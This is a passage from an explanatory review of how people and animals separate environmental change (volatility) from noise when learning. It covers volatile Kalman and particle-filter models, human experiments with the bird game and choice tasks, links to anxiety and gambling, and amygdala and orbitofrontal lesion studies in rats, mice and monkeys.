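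Piray and Daw (2020), in *A simple model for learning in volatile environments*, gave up the option of stacking further levels in exchange for a simpler calculation. Their volatile Kalman filter uses the ordinary Kalman filter to track the true value, but replaces the known volatility with an estimate that has its own error-driven update:

new volatility = old volatility + λ × (estimated squared step − old volatility)

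The learner cannot see the latest step in the true value, so it estimates the squared step from how far its own estimate just moved and how uncertain it was before and after. The constant λ, between 0 and 1, is a learning rate for the volatility. If λ is 0, the volatility never changes and the model reduces to the ordinary Kalman filter.

For continuous outcomes, the volatile Kalman filter treats the noise as a fixed number, which works as long as the number is right. Suppose a learner in the game with the slow bird wrongly assumes a noise of 16 instead of 38.5, and adjusts only the volatility until the expected variance of the changes matches the observed 81. It arrives at a volatility of 81 − 2 × 16 = 49, which is the value for the fast bird. It then uses a learning rate of 0.79 instead of 0.27, which raises the squared error of its estimates from about 15 to 29.

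Change-point researchers had often made the opposite simplification. Matthew Nassar and colleagues' models for predicting jumping numbers estimate the noise but treat the chance of a jump as known, so neither line of work estimated both.

### Inferring both at once

Piray and Daw's 2021 model infers the true value, the volatility and the noise together, and allows all three to change over time. Exact calculation is impractical, so they used a particle filter, which keeps a limited set of guesses, called particles, and gives more weight to those that predict well. Each particle is a guess at the volatility and the noise. Given both, a Kalman filter can calculate the estimate of the true value exactly, so each particle has its own filter. About 100 particles were enough for a good approximation.

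After each outcome, the model takes three steps. First, it changes each particle's volatility and noise by a small random amount, since the real volatility and noise may have changed. Second, it reweights each particle by how probable the outcome was under that particle's prediction. If a few particles hold most of the weight, the model copies those with high weights and drops the others. Third, it updates each particle's estimate of the true value using that particle's own Kalman learning rate. The model's overall estimate and learning rate are weighted averages across the particles.

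A simplified case with two particles, and without the random changes of the first step, shows how this separates change from noise. One particle holds the values of the fast bird and light wind (*v* = 49, *s* = 16) and the other those of the slow bird and stronger wind (*v* = 4, *s* = 38.5). They start with equal weight, both predict that the next bag will land at 0, and their average learning rate is 0.53. The bag then lands at 15. This is unlikely under both particles but slightly less so under the fast-bird particle, so that particle's weight rises to 62%, which raises the average learning rate to 0.60.

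The next bag gives much stronger evidence about which particle is right. The fast-bird particle's estimate has moved to about 12, and the slow-bird particle's only to about 4. If the second bag also lands at 15, the fast-bird particle was closer, so its weight rises to 79% and the average learning rate to 0.69. If the second bag lands back at 0, the slow-bird particle was closer, so the fast-bird particle's weight falls to 39% and the average learning rate to 0.48. The model responds to the correlation without calculating it, because particles with the wrong mixture of volatility and noise predict the next outcome badly.

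Piray and Daw tested the full model on simulated random walks that combined low or high volatility with low or high noise. On average over 10,000 runs, its estimates of volatility and noise followed the true levels, and its learning rate rose with volatility and fell with noise. The simulations matched the model's assumptions about how the true value moves, so they show that the inference is possible but not that it would work equally well in every environment. Piray and Daw also reported that the model raises its learning rate after sudden jumps, even though it assumes gradual drift.

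The model still depends on prior assumptions. Two constants set how readily it revises its estimates of volatility and noise. If volatility is easier to revise, the model attributes more of each surprise to volatility, and the learner tends to react quickly. The 2024 version replaces these constants with two prior probabilities: that the volatility has changed on any given trial, and that the noise has. Learners with different prior assumptions can therefore draw different conclusions from the same outcomes without miscalculating, especially when they have seen few outcomes.

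Some simpler learning algorithms adjust their learning rate in proportion to the product of recent prediction errors, so a large product leads to a large adjustment. Piray and Daw's 2024 model predicts instead that the learning rate changes most when the product is close to zero. They explain that the evidence for volatility and noise is then evenly balanced, so a slightly positive product on one trial followed by a slightly negative one on the next can shift the explanation from volatility to noise.

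### What happens when one explanation is missing

Volatility and noise can each account for the same surprises, so evidence for one lowers the estimate of the other. Statisticians call this explaining away. If a homeowner finds a wet lawn and then learns that the sprinkler was on, rain becomes less likely, although the sprinkler does not prevent rain. In the two bird games, *v* + 2*s* must equal 81, so each extra unit of noise the player infers lowers the inferred volatility by two units.

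This competition fails if the learner can consider only one of the causes. Piray and Daw simulated this by "lesioning" their model. They held its estimate of either noise or volatility at the starting value while it kept learning the other. The resulting noise-blind and volatility-blind learners each moved their learning rate in the wrong direction when the factor they could not track changed.

A simplified calculation gives a rough estimate of the effect's size. It uses the four combinations of noise and volatility from Piray and Daw's simulations, with the same fixed values for the missing factor (2 for noise, 1 for volatility). It replaces the particle filter with a Kalman filter that has settled on the best-fitting value of the remaining factor for a very long record.

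| Volatility and noise | Best rate | Noise-blind learner | Volatility-blind learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both low (*v* = 0.5, *s* = 1) | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| High volatility (*v* = 1.5, *s* = 1) | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| High noise (*v* = 0.5, *s* = 3) | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Both high (*v* = 1.5, *s* = 3) | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.42 |

When volatility is low and noise rises from 1 to 3, the best rate falls from 0.50 to 0.33, but the noise-blind learner's rate rises from 0.34 to 0.47. When noise is low and volatility rises from 0.5 to 1.5, the best rate rises from 0.50 to 0.69, but the volatility-blind learner's rate falls from 0.66 to 0.58. Each learner still adjusts its rate in the right direction when the factor it can represent changes. More data would not help either learner, because these are the rates they reach after an unlimited number of outcomes.

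The table also shows that a blind learner's rate can be too high in some conditions and too low in others. The noise-blind learner is too slow when noise is low, because it assumes more noise than there is, and too fast when noise is high. Researchers can therefore learn less from its average learning rate than from how the rate changes between conditions, and they need to vary volatility and noise separately to see this pattern.

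Experiments that vary only volatility can be misleading. Suppose the noise-blind learner assumes a noise of 0.1 instead of 2. It treats nearly every surprise as change, so its learning rate is about 0.96 even when volatility is low. When volatility rises, the rate has almost no room to increase and reaches only 0.97, while the best rate goes from 0.50 to 0.69. A researcher might conclude that the learner is insensitive to volatility, when the error is in how it handles noise. Piray and Daw argue that this explains some findings about anxious people.

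A researcher who sees only how far a learner updates also cannot recover its separate beliefs about volatility and noise. Piray and Daw noted in 2024 that when both are constant, one can infer only their ratio from a Kalman filter's learning rates. A learner that overestimates volatility can therefore behave exactly like one that underestimates noise. Changes in the learning rate from trial to trial can provide further evidence, but only if the researcher makes assumptions about how the learner revises its beliefs.

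### Coarse estimates instead of missing ones

A learner may represent noise imprecisely, or not at all. Pulcu and Browning compared these possibilities using a grid-based model much like that of Behrens and colleagues, but extended to infer noise. The model infers five quantities: the current average outcome, the volatility, the noise, and how fast the volatility and the noise can each change.

Pulcu and Browning made two blind versions of their model, one unable to follow changes in noise and the other unable to follow changes in volatility. Each had to assume one typical level of the quantity it could not follow for the whole task. As in Piray and Daw's simulations, both versions adjusted their learning rate in the wrong direction. Pulcu and Browning used a different method of inference and a task with sudden jumps instead of a random walk, so the reversal does not seem to depend on the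 particle filter or on gradual drift.

They made the estimates coarse by reducing the number of levels in the grid. The full model had 20 levels for each form of uncertainty, and the coarsest had only two, "high" and "low". They fitted the number of levels to each participant's choices, separately for volatility and noise, and the fits gave fewer levels for noise. The resulting model learned faster when volatility was high, as it should, but its learning rate did not change reliably with noise. When it misclassified a high-noise trial, it tended to label it as high-volatility.

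The coarse model therefore shows a weaker form of the same misattribution. Explaining away still occurs, but the less precise scale captures changes in noise poorly, so the model attributes part of the remaining variability to volatility. On some trials it correctly attributes the variability to noise and lowers its learning rate, while on others it attributes noise to change and raises its learning rate, so the average change in learning rate can be close to zero.

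Pulcu and Browning acknowledged that their comparison favored the coarse model. They had fitted only that model to people's choices, not the full or blind versions, so some of its closer match to human learning rates was to be expected. As a check, they fitted another model that represented the average outcome coarsely, instead of the volatility and noise. Unlike the participants, this model learned more slowly when noise was high, so fitting alone did not produce the closer match.

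A learner with coarse estimates and a noise-blind learner should also behave differently when noise is easy to recognize. In Pulcu and Browning's task, noise and volatility produced outcomes over a similar range. In an earlier task by Nassar and colleagues, the noise had a standard deviation of 5 or 10, while the jumps averaged about 100. When Pulcu and Browning ran their coarse model on the outcomes from that earlier task, it correctly used a lower learning rate in the noisier blocks. A learner with coarse estimates can thus respond correctly to noise in one experiment and hardly at all in another, whereas a noise-blind learner cannot tell noise from volatility even when the difference is obvious.

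## Do people separate change from noise?

People generally learn faster when the world changes more, but researchers disagree about whether they also learn more slowly when outcomes are noisier. Varying the noise is the more revealing test, because a learner that can't recognize noise also learns faster when volatility rises. Its learning rate moves in the wrong direction only when the noise changes.

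### Learning faster when the world changes

Bruckner and colleagues credit a 2007 experiment by Behrens and colleagues with the first evidence that people use higher learning rates when reward probabilities change often. Eighteen people chose repeatedly between a blue and a green rectangle, one of which was correct on each trial. In a stable phase of 120 trials, blue was correct 75% of the time. In a volatile phase of 170 trials, the better color was correct 80% of the time and switched every 30 or 40 trials. Half the participants did the volatile phase first.

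The researchers fitted the error-driven update's learning rate to each person's choices in the later part of each phase. The fitted rates were higher in the volatile phase, whichever phase came first. Their averages were within one standard error of those of the Bayesian learner, which infers volatility from outcomes. The Bayesian learner also predicted people's choices better than an error-driven model with a separate learning rate for every person and phase, even though the researchers had fitted only the error-driven model's rates to the data.

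A second group of 18 people did a shorter version of the task in an fMRI scanner. The anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, was more active when the Bayesian learner's estimate of volatility was higher. This effect appeared only while people were watching the outcome, when they would need to decide how much to learn from it. Ten other factors, including the size of the surprise and the difficulty of the choice, did not explain it. People with a stronger signal also had higher learning rates overall, and the signal accounted for about 27% of the variation in learning rates between people. But the difference in learning rates between the stable and volatile phases was only a trend in the scanner, where people completed 120 trials instead of 290.

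Behrens and colleagues did not vary noise independently of volatility. The variance of the outcomes was slightly lower in the volatile phase (about 0.16) than in the stable phase (about 0.19), which would itself justify a slightly higher learning rate. The experiment shows that people respond to volatility, but a learner that ignored noise would have responded in the same way.

Later experiments have usually found the same response to volatility. In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, people again adapted their learning rates, although they chose the option with the higher expected value less often in the volatile environment (73% of trials) than in the stable one (82%).

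People can also use a lower learning rate when the environment is volatile. In *Stochastic decisions support optimal foraging of volatile environments* (Lloyd, McKay and Furl, 2025), 91 adolescents and 90 adults collected apples in two virtual orchards. Each tree gave fewer apples the longer a player stayed, and moving to a new tree took six seconds. In the stable orchard, the first harvest from a new tree averaged 10 apples, and each later harvest was about 12% smaller than the last. In the volatile orchard, the size of the first harvest and the speed of the decline switched every 30 decisions. The researchers' simulations favored a higher learning rate in the volatile orchard than in the stable one, but the players used a lower one.

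In a foraging task, unlike a choice between two colors, the player sees one tree at a time and has to judge whether the rest of the orchard is worth the walk. Lloyd and colleagues had considered beforehand that people might handle volatility in such tasks by choosing more randomly, and so sampling new trees more often, instead of by raising their learning rate. Given results like these, *Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making* calls the evidence on volatility "equivocal". The rise in learning rates under volatility is well established for choices between options that are always available, but much less so in other tasks.

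### Two experiments that varied both

The evidence on noise was unclear from the start. In the 2010 study that introduced the reduced Bayesian model, Matthew Nassar and three colleagues asked people to predict numbers scattered around an average that occasionally jumped. People changed their predictions more when a new number was far from what they expected, and less when they had already seen many similar numbers. They therefore responded to both signs of a jump and accumulated evidence, though some did so much more strongly than others. Pulcu and Browning cite Nassar's work as evidence that people learn more slowly from noisier outcomes if the noise is easy to tell from the jumps, but Piray and Daw consider the evidence on noise from the same line of work weak or mixed.

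In other studies, researchers told people how noisy the outcomes were. Diederen and Schultz showed the noise level as a bar on the screen, and Lee and colleagues announced it at the start of each block. In both studies, people used lower learning rates when noise was higher. This shows that people can adjust appropriately for noise when they are told its level, though estimating it from outcomes alone is harder.

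Piray and Daw tested this by running their bird game online with 223 people and then with another 420. Each person played all four combinations of bird and wind in random order, with 50 bags in each. The position of the bucket is a prediction, so the researchers could measure the learning rate directly by comparing how far people moved the bucket with how far they had missed.

In both experiments, learning rates rose with volatility and fell with noise, but by less than they should have. The Kalman filter's rate is on average 0.38 higher for the fast bird than for the slow one, and 0.20 lower in strong wind than in light wind. In the first experiment, players' rates differed on average by only about 0.05 or 0.09 for volatility and 0.06 or 0.12 for noise, depending on how the regression codes the conditions. Noise therefore affected people at least as much as volatility did, although volatility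 should have had nearly twice the effect. Players also learned too fast overall, especially when the bird was slow.

Players differed widely around these averages. In the first experiment, almost 30% wrongly raised their learning rate when the wind was stronger, and 35% wrongly lowered it when the bird was faster. When Piray and Daw fitted a Kalman filter to each person's predictions, only 8% made both mistakes. Some of the reversals are probably measurement error, since the learning rate for each condition comes from just 50 trials. But in the second experiment, players who reversed either effect also performed worse.

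Players also used the order of outcomes. They raised their learning rate after two errors in the same direction, a sign of volatility, and lowered it after two errors in opposite directions, a sign of noise. They took longest to respond when the product of the two errors was close to zero, meaning the evidence favored neither cause. Their learning rates also changed most on those trials, as Piray and Daw's model predicts. This result is less convincing than the one for response times, because the product is often small when an error is small, and a learning rate calculated by dividing a movement by a small error is unstable.

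The same data contain signs that people mistook some noise for change, though not enough to reverse their average response. When Piray and Daw fitted their joint model to the players' predictions, its estimate of volatility was higher in strong wind, though wind should not have affected it. The bird's actual speed had a larger effect on that estimate. The model's estimate of noise did not rise significantly when the bird was faster.

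Pulcu and Browning got a different result with 70 people in a laboratory. On each trial, participants chose between two shapes and then saw how much money they had won and lost, each shown as a colored portion of a bar worth £1. They could also work out what the other shape would have paid. They completed six blocks of 60 trials, the first for practice. The average amount stayed the same in low-volatility blocks, but in high-volatility blocks it jumped every 9 to 15 trials between a low range (25 to 40 pence) and a high range (60 to 75 pence). Amounts varied around the average with a standard deviation of 5 pence when noise was low and 35 pence when it was high.

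People again learned faster when volatility was high, but noise had no overall effect on their learning rates. When volatility was high, learning rates were slightly lower with more noise, but the difference was not significant. When volatility was low, learning rates were significantly higher with more noise, although they should have been lower. People also chose the shape favored by the previous outcome more often when noise was high, which is a cruder measure of how strongly outcomes influenced them.

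Pulcu and Browning attribute this to coarse estimates of noise, which lead people to mistake much of it for volatility. Because they had fitted their coarse model to the same choices, they used pupil size as a separate check, since pupils tend to widen when people revise their beliefs. Pupil size did not follow the actual conditions as expected. Pupils were no larger when volatility was high, and they were larger when noise was high. When the researchers sorted the trials by the coarse model's estimates instead, pupils were larger when estimated volatility was high and smaller when estimated noise was high.

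The coarse model's noise estimates also explained some variation in pupil size that the full Bayesian model's did not, although the effect was only just significant (*p* = 0.04). Its volatility estimates explained no additional variation. The pupil data therefore support the view that people track noise badly over the view that they ignore it. The data do not show that the brain stores noise on a scale with only a few levels, and Pulcu and Browning do not claim this.

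### Why the results differ

Pulcu and Browning's smaller sample, which Piray and Daw point to, probably does not explain why the two studies' results differ. Pulcu and Browning recruited enough people to detect an effect of 0.35 standard deviations 80% of the time, and Piray and Daw's noise effect was about 0.43 standard deviations in their first experiment. A sample of 70 would detect an effect of that size more than 90% of the time. A small sample would also not explain why noise significantly raised learning rates when volatility was low. Piray and Daw's other suggestion, that binary outcomes may have hidden the effect of noise, does not apply because Pulcu and Browning's participants saw graded amounts of money.

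The two tasks differed in how much a good learner should respond to noise. Pulcu and Browning ran their full Bayesian model, with no coarsening, on the outcomes participants saw. Relative to the variation in its learning rates, the model's response to volatility was about four and a half times as large as its response to noise. Even a very good learner would therefore have shown only a modest effect of noise in this task. Volatility was easy to notice, at least when noise was low, because jumps of roughly 35 pence stood out against a scatter of 5 pence. Piray and Daw, by contrast, chose the bird game's volatility and noise levels because those levels had produced robust effects in pilot tests.

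Different instructions are another likely reason. Piray and Daw told players that the bird moved at random, that wind blew the bags off course, and that each block had a new bird and new wind conditions. Players practiced with a visible bird before it disappeared, and those who failed a comprehension quiz could not take part, which excluded 70 of the 490 people who signed up for the second experiment. In reply to a reviewer, Pulcu and Browning said they had told participants only that there were six blocks and that the best option might change. Their participants therefore had no reason to think of noise and volatility as separate, or to expect them to differ between blocks.

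A third experiment also gave few instructions and found no drop in learning rates. In *The relationship between anxious traits and learning about changes in stochasticity*, McCoy and Lawson (2025) asked 80 people to find a coin under a blue or an orange cup. Across four blocks of 135 trials, the better cup switched either three or seven times per block, and the noise was at one of two levels that differed by about 10%. The researchers told participants that the best cup might change and that they should work out when to switch. They then ran a preregistered replication with 152 new people.

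Learning rates did not fall in either experiment when noise rose. In the first, the rate for learning from wins rose with noise when there were few reversals. More reversals raised the rate for learning from losses in both experiments, but only when noise was low. Noise also affected choices. When reversals were frequent, people in the noisier blocks chose less consistently because they relied less on the difference they had learned between the cups' values.

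This points to a weakness of choice tasks. A choice between two cups shows only which one the player picked, while a bucket's position shows what the player expects. Researchers therefore have to fit a model to the choices to estimate both how fast people learn and how consistently they choose. If noise affects both, the model can attribute some of the effect of slower learning to inconsistent choice, or the reverse.

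Choice alone doesn't seem to prevent people from adapting to noise, though. Fang and Piray gave 723 people the beach game with the sea lion and a second version in which they had to avoid the side a hidden turtle had visited, where they risked a jellyfish sting. The instructions explained that the animal switched sides independently of the waves. In both games, estimated learning rates rose with volatility and fell with noise. These estimates come from a fitted model that itself infers volatility and noise, so the model may have contributed some of the pattern. The bird game does not have this problem, and Fang and Piray found the same result there with 2,532 people.

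| Experiment | People | Response | Did the instructions describe both causes? | Effect of higher volatility on learning rate | Effect of higher noise on learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piray and Daw, bird game | 223 and 420 | Prediction | Yes | Rise | Fall |
| Fang and Piray, bird game | 2,532 | Prediction | Yes | Rise | Fall |
| Fang and Piray, beach games | 723 | Choice | Yes | Rise | Fall |
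| Pulcu and Browning | 70 | Choice | No | Rise | No consistent effect |
| McCoy and Lawson | 80 and 152 | Choice | No | Rise when noise was low | No fall |

The results correspond more closely to the instructions than to the type of response or the number of participants. But the experiments differ in many other ways, and none kept the task the same while changing what participants knew about it. Piray is also an author of all the experiments in which noise lowered the learning rate. If the instructions are the reason, the findings are compatible. People would be able to estimate how much a moving bird and a gusting wind each contribute when they know about both, but would do much worse when they have to discover that there are two causes. Daily life is often more like the second case, since nobody tells a commuter which kinds of delay to expect.

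### What an average learning rate can hide

All these experiments compare average learning rates, on the assumption that a good learner's average falls when noise rises. In *Environmental dynamics shape human learning*, Foucault, Weber and Hunt argue that this is not always true, because noise also makes errors larger. If the true value can jump, a learner should use a high learning rate after a large error.

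In the helicopter game from McGuire and colleagues, players should learn more slowly from the same large miss when the bags scatter more widely, but large misses are also more common then. A typical miss is about 10 units with the narrow scatter, where the right learning rate is 0.11, and about 25 units with the wide scatter, where it is 0.13. Between jumps, a player who follows the change-point rule perfectly can therefore have a slightly higher average learning rate when there is more noise.

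The effect is much weaker when the true value drifts, because the best learning rate then does not depend on the size of the error. This is consistent with the bird game, where noise lowered average rates. Pulcu and Browning's high-volatility blocks had jumps, and their participants did not know how the amounts would change. Foucault and colleagues suggest that these participants mistook large chance errors for jumps, which would raise their learning rates in noisy blocks. This could have happened alongside coarse estimation. The behavior would still be incorrect, because Pulcu and Browning's full Bayesian model learned more slowly from the noisier outcomes.

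Ikwunne and colleagues give another reason to look beyond the average. In a new experiment and earlier data, including those of Behrens and colleagues, they found that the learning rate depends nonlinearly on the size of the prediction error. In the simplest rule they consider, the rate grows with the square of the error. At one setting, an error of 0.5 gives a learning rate of 0.25 and an error of 0.9 gives 0.81. Someone following such a rule would learn faster whenever errors grew, whatever the cause, unless they also adjusted the rule for noise.

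Foucault and colleagues tested whether people make that adjustment. In their game, a star sent out beams in different directions, and players placed a paddle on a ring around it to catch the next one. The beams' average direction jumped from time to time in one experiment and drifted in the other, with 30 people in each. In both, the spread of the beams switched between narrow and wide. Players also chose the paddle's width. A catch earned 10 points with a narrow paddle and 5 with a wide one, and a miss lost 10 points with either, so the choice of width showed how much scatter the player expected.

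Players learned in a way that suited each world. Their learning rate rose steeply with the size of the error in the world with jumps, and varied much less with it in the world with drift. For errors of the same size, the learning rate was lower when the beams were more scattered. All 30 players in the first experiment behaved more like a Bayesian model that expects jumps than like one that expects drift. In the second experiment, only 3 of the 30 did.

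The paddle widths are more direct evidence that people can separate change from noise. In the experiment with jumps, players used the wide paddle on 49% of trials when the scatter was wide and on 18% when it was narrow. A jump in the star's direction and an increase in scatter both produce sudden large errors, but players kept the wide paddle for about two beams on average after a jump and for nearly ten after an increase in scatter. A learner that treated every surprise as a change would have no reason to keep using the wide paddle. These players, like those in the bird game, had received a full explanation of what could change.

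A reviewer of the paper objected that part of the learning-rate pattern might come from perseveration, meaning that players left the paddle where it was. With jumps, players moved it on only about 20% of the trials with the smallest errors, whereas a fully Bayesian learner would almost always move it a little. If a player with a constant learning rate of 0.5 moved on only a fifth of the trials with small errors but on every trial with a large one, the average rate would be 0.1 for small errors and 0.5 for large ones. The player would then seem to adapt even though the underlying rate never changed. The reviewer asked for a comparison with a constant-rate learner that leaves the paddle in place as often as players do, and Foucault and colleagues agreed to add one.

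The objection applies more to the link between error size and learning rate than to the paddle widths. Foucault and colleagues also found that the learning rate rose more steeply with jumps than with drift when they left out the trials without movement, although the reviewer noted that the human curve was then much shallower. Perseveration also can't explain why learning rates fell with noise in the bird game. Strong wind makes errors larger, so a player who ignores small errors would move the bucket more often and seem to learn faster. But the same habit could explain part of the rise with volatility, since a fast bird also makes errors larger.

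### Anxiety and behavioral addiction

Regularly mistaking noise for change might affect people's mental health. Piray and Daw proposed in 2021 that anxious people underestimate noise and so treat bad luck as a sign that things have become worse. Earlier studies had linked anxiety to a weaker response to volatility, but most had not varied noise, so they could not rule out underestimation of noise as the cause.

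Fang and Piray tested the proposal with the 2,532 people who played the bird game. Players also filled in questionnaires on topics including anxiety, depression, gambling, compulsive buying and video games. A statistical analysis reduced the answers to two dimensions, which Fang and Piray call Internalizing and Externalizing. Internalizing mostly reflects anxiety and depression, while Externalizing here mostly reflects gambling and, to a lesser extent, other compulsive behavior.

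They then used cutoffs from the earlier bird-game data to pick out three groups of players with clear patterns. The 526 intact learners correctly raised their learning rate for volatility and lowered it for noise, both by more than the average. The 349 noise-blind learners raised it for both, and the 315 volatility-blind learners lowered it for both. More than half of the players fitted none of these groups.

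Noise-blind learners had higher Internalizing (anxiety and depression) scores than volatility-blind learners, and lower Externalizing scores. Both differences were statistically significant but very small. Group membership explained about 1% of the variation in each score, which is a difference of roughly 0.2 standard deviations. A randomly chosen noise-blind learner would have a higher Internalizing score than a randomly chosen volatility-blind learner about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The task therefore could not identify anxious people or problem gamblers.

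Fang and Piray's groups also look more like the ends of a continuous range than distinct types of learner. If people's responses to volatility and to noise followed two unrelated bell curves, with averages and spreads like those in the bird-game data, a rough calculation puts about 12% of people in each of the two blind groups. The actual figures were 14% and 12%. Part of the range reflects measurement error.

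The whole sample gives less support to the proposal about anxiety. If anxious people underestimated noise, those with higher Internalizing scores should have lowered their learning rate less when noise rose, but there was no such relationship. These people did have slightly higher learning rates overall. People with higher Externalizing scores raised their learning rate less when volatility increased. Each of these two relationships explains about 0.5% of the variation.

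McCoy and Lawson's results show how easily such small effects can fail to replicate. In their first experiment, people with more anxious traits switched cups after a loss more often when noise was high, as the noise-blind account predicts. None of that experiment's links between anxiety and learning reappeared in the larger, preregistered second experiment. Instead, anxiety was related to how often people repeated a choice after a win, and this relationship depended on both volatility and noise. The learning rate for wins also rose more with noise in the more anxious half of participants, but only when reversals were frequent. Both experiments can count as support for the proposal only if it doesn't predict which measure will change, which would make it hard to refute.

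The link between Externalizing scores and a weak response to volatility has held up better. Fang and Piray found it again in their beach games, both when players were seeking treasure and when they were avoiding stings. It fits the way some gamblers keep betting on a strategy that has stopped working. The link between Internalizing scores and faster learning overall also reappeared, but when the two games were analyzed separately, it was significant only in the one with stings. The players came from the same pool as those in the bird game, so the results show that the links hold across tasks, but don't show whether they hold in a new sample. All the symptom scores came from online questionnaires, and nobody has yet tested the same links in people with a clinical diagnosis.

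## Evidence from animals and from brain signals

In animals, researchers can damage or silence part of the brain and see how the learning rate changes. They can also draw on decades of research into conditioning, in which an animal learns that a cue such as a tone or a light predicts food or a shock. That research produced two seemingly contradictory theories of learning speed.

### Reliable cues and surprising cues

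Experiments support two opposing theories of which cues animals learn about faster. Nicholas Mackintosh proposed in 1975 that animals learn faster about cues that have been reliable predictors. John Pearce and Geoffrey Hall proposed in 1980 that animals learn faster about cues that have recently led to surprises, since there is little left to learn about a cue whose consequences are already known.

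Hall and Pearce taught rats that a tone predicted a moderate shock, and then made the shock stronger. Just before the change, one group heard the tone a few times without any shock. These rats learned about the stronger shock much faster than the others. A Kalman filter with fixed values for volatility and noise can't explain this, because its learning rate depends only on how many trials a rat has had, not on what happened in them.

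The best-known evidence for Mackintosh's rule is the partial reinforcement extinction effect. Two groups of animals see a cue equally often, but a reward follows it every time for one group and only half the time for the other. When the rewards end, the animals that were always rewarded stop responding to the cue sooner.

A learner with a constant learning rate would do the reverse. Suppose its learning rate is 0.2 and it expects a reward of 1 after the reliable cue and 0.5 after the unreliable one. Once rewards stop, the expected reward falls below 0.1 after 11 trials for the reliable cue and after only 8 for the unreliable one. Animals used to irregular rewards must therefore learn less from each missing reward.

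Piray and Daw simulated both experiments with their 2021 model, which infers volatility and noise together. The omissions raised the inferred volatility and left the inferred noise almost unchanged, so learning sped up, whereas partial reinforcement mainly raised the inferred noise, so learning slowed down. The order of the surprises explains the difference. The omissions came together after a long stable period, which suggests a change, while partial reinforcement mixes rewards and missing rewards throughout training, which suggests noise. A model that infers only volatility attributes the missing rewards under partial reinforcement to change and wrongly predicts faster extinction.

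Piray and Daw were reinterpreting results they already knew when they ran their simulations, and they acknowledge that many of the individual findings may have other explanations. Their model covers only how fast animals learn about a single cue, while both older theories also covered how cues compete for attention. They credit Gallistel and Gibbon with an earlier version of the statistical explanation of the extinction effect. If rewards arrive half the time, five misses in a row still have a probability of 1 in 32, whereas a single miss is already strange if the reward has never failed before. A stronger test of the joint account would give two groups the same number of omissions, scattered for one and clustered for the other, and predict in advance which group would relearn faster.

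### What amygdala damage does to learning

The amygdala, a structure deep in the brain, helps animals learn which cues predict rewards and threats. Holland and Gallagher studied rats with damage to one part of it, the central nucleus. The rats first learned that a light was followed by a tone, with food on half of the trials. In a second, shorter phase, some rats continued this training unchanged. For the others, the light was now followed by the tone and food on half of the trials and by nothing on the rest.

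In the test that followed, intact rats learned faster if their training had changed than if it had stayed the same. Rats with amygdala damage showed the opposite pattern.

The shift lowered the damaged rats' learning rate instead of raising it, which is more informative than no effect would have been. No effect could have meant that the rats failed to notice the shift, or that they noticed it but could not change their learning rate. The reversal shows that the surprise still affected their learning, as it would in a learner blind to volatility. When Piray and Daw held their model's volatility at a low fixed value, the shift likewise raised its estimate of noise and lowered its learning rate. The match supports their idea that separate parts of the brain handle volatility and noise, though they already knew the rats' result when they chose this way of modeling the damage.

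They make a similar argument about monkeys that Costa and colleagues tested. The monkeys chose between two shapes for 80 trials, and the better shape switched somewhere between trials 30 and 50. Amygdala damage impaired performance more when the better shape always gave a reward and the other never did than when they gave rewards 60% and 40% of the time, even though the first version is much easier. In the model, a switch after perfectly regular rewards causes a very large surprise, which a learner that cannot detect volatility mistakes for noise. People with damage to both amygdalae tend to show the same pattern. But the 60/40 version is hard even for intact monkeys, so damage has less room to lower performance, which could account for part of the difference.

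Stolyarova and Izquierdo (2017), in *Complementary contributions of basolateral amygdala and orbitofrontal cortex to value learning*, used a task with both noise and real changes in the delay before a reward. Rats chose between two pictures on a touchscreen, and each choice earned a sugar pellet after a delay. The delay averaged 10 seconds for both pictures, with a standard deviation of 1 second for one and 4 seconds for the other. At times the average delay for one picture dropped to 5 seconds or rose to 20 seconds for five sessions of 60 trials each.

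All eight intact rats changed their preferences after every kind of shift, so they could detect a real change even when delays varied. They responded more strongly to an improvement in the noisy option than in the steady one, but less strongly to a deterioration. Stolyarova and Izquierdo suggest that this may be because each extra second of waiting matters less to animals than the one before, so a few very short waits can make a variable option attractive.

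Researchers compared three groups of eight rats: one with damage to the basolateral amygdala, one with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex at the front of the brain, and one with sham surgery. The choices of the sham group best fitted a model in which surprises raise the learning rate and known variability reduces the effect of each error. The best model for rats with amygdala damage kept the adjustment for variability but not the increase in learning rate after surprises. The reverse was true for rats with orbitofrontal damage.

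Other measures support the orbitofrontal result. Intact rats reacted more to delays outside the range they had experienced than to delays within it, but rats with orbitofrontal damage reacted the same way to both. While waiting, the rats with damage checked for the pellet mostly around the average delay, as if they knew the average but not the spread.

The effects of the two injuries only partly resemble volatility-blindness and noise-blindness. A noise-blind learner should learn too fast when outcomes are noisy, but the rats with orbitofrontal damage had a lower fitted learning rate than the sham group (0.05 against 0.09). The rats with amygdala damage responded normally to shifts in the steady option and more strongly than the sham group when the noisy option got worse. Both injuries also made rats avoid the noisy option before any shift, which complicates the comparison.

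A newer rat experiment also links the basolateral amygdala to surprise. In *The basolateral amygdala complex and perirhinal cortex represent focal and peripheral states*, learning about a familiar cue required a type of receptor in this region when the event that usually followed the cue was omitted, but not when it occurred. Surprise is one possible reason given in the paper for the difference.

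### Mice and monkeys in changing tasks

In *Serotonin neurons modulate learning rate through uncertainty* (2022), Grossman, Bari and Cohen demonstrated a close counterpart to the partial reinforcement effect in how mice make choices. According to the study's 2020 preprint, 48 thirsty mice chose between two spouts, each of which gave water with a probability such as 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. Each spout's probability changed independently and without warning every 20 to 35 trials.

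Occasionally the reward probabilities of both spouts changed at almost the same time. In some of these cases, the better spout fell from 0.9 to 0.1 while the other rose from 0.1 to 0.9. In others, the better spout fell from only 0.5 to 0.1, while the other again rose from 0.1 to 0.9. The mice switched sooner when the better spout had started at 0.9. A model with constant learning rates couldn't reproduce this difference.

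Grossman and colleagues explained it with a model that keeps a running average of the size of its prediction errors, which they call expected uncertainty. The model learns faster when new errors are larger than this average. If a spout gives a reward 90% of the time and the mouse knows it, the errors average 0.18, so a miss produces an error of 0.9, five times the average. If a spout gives a reward 50% of the time, every outcome produces an error of 0.5, so the error from a miss is no larger than average and the learning rate stays low.

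The model needed to vary the learning rate only for outcomes worse than expected. This may be specific to the task. In *Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making*, rats and pigeons that classified sounds or shades of gray adjusted their choices after receiving a reward but not after missing one.

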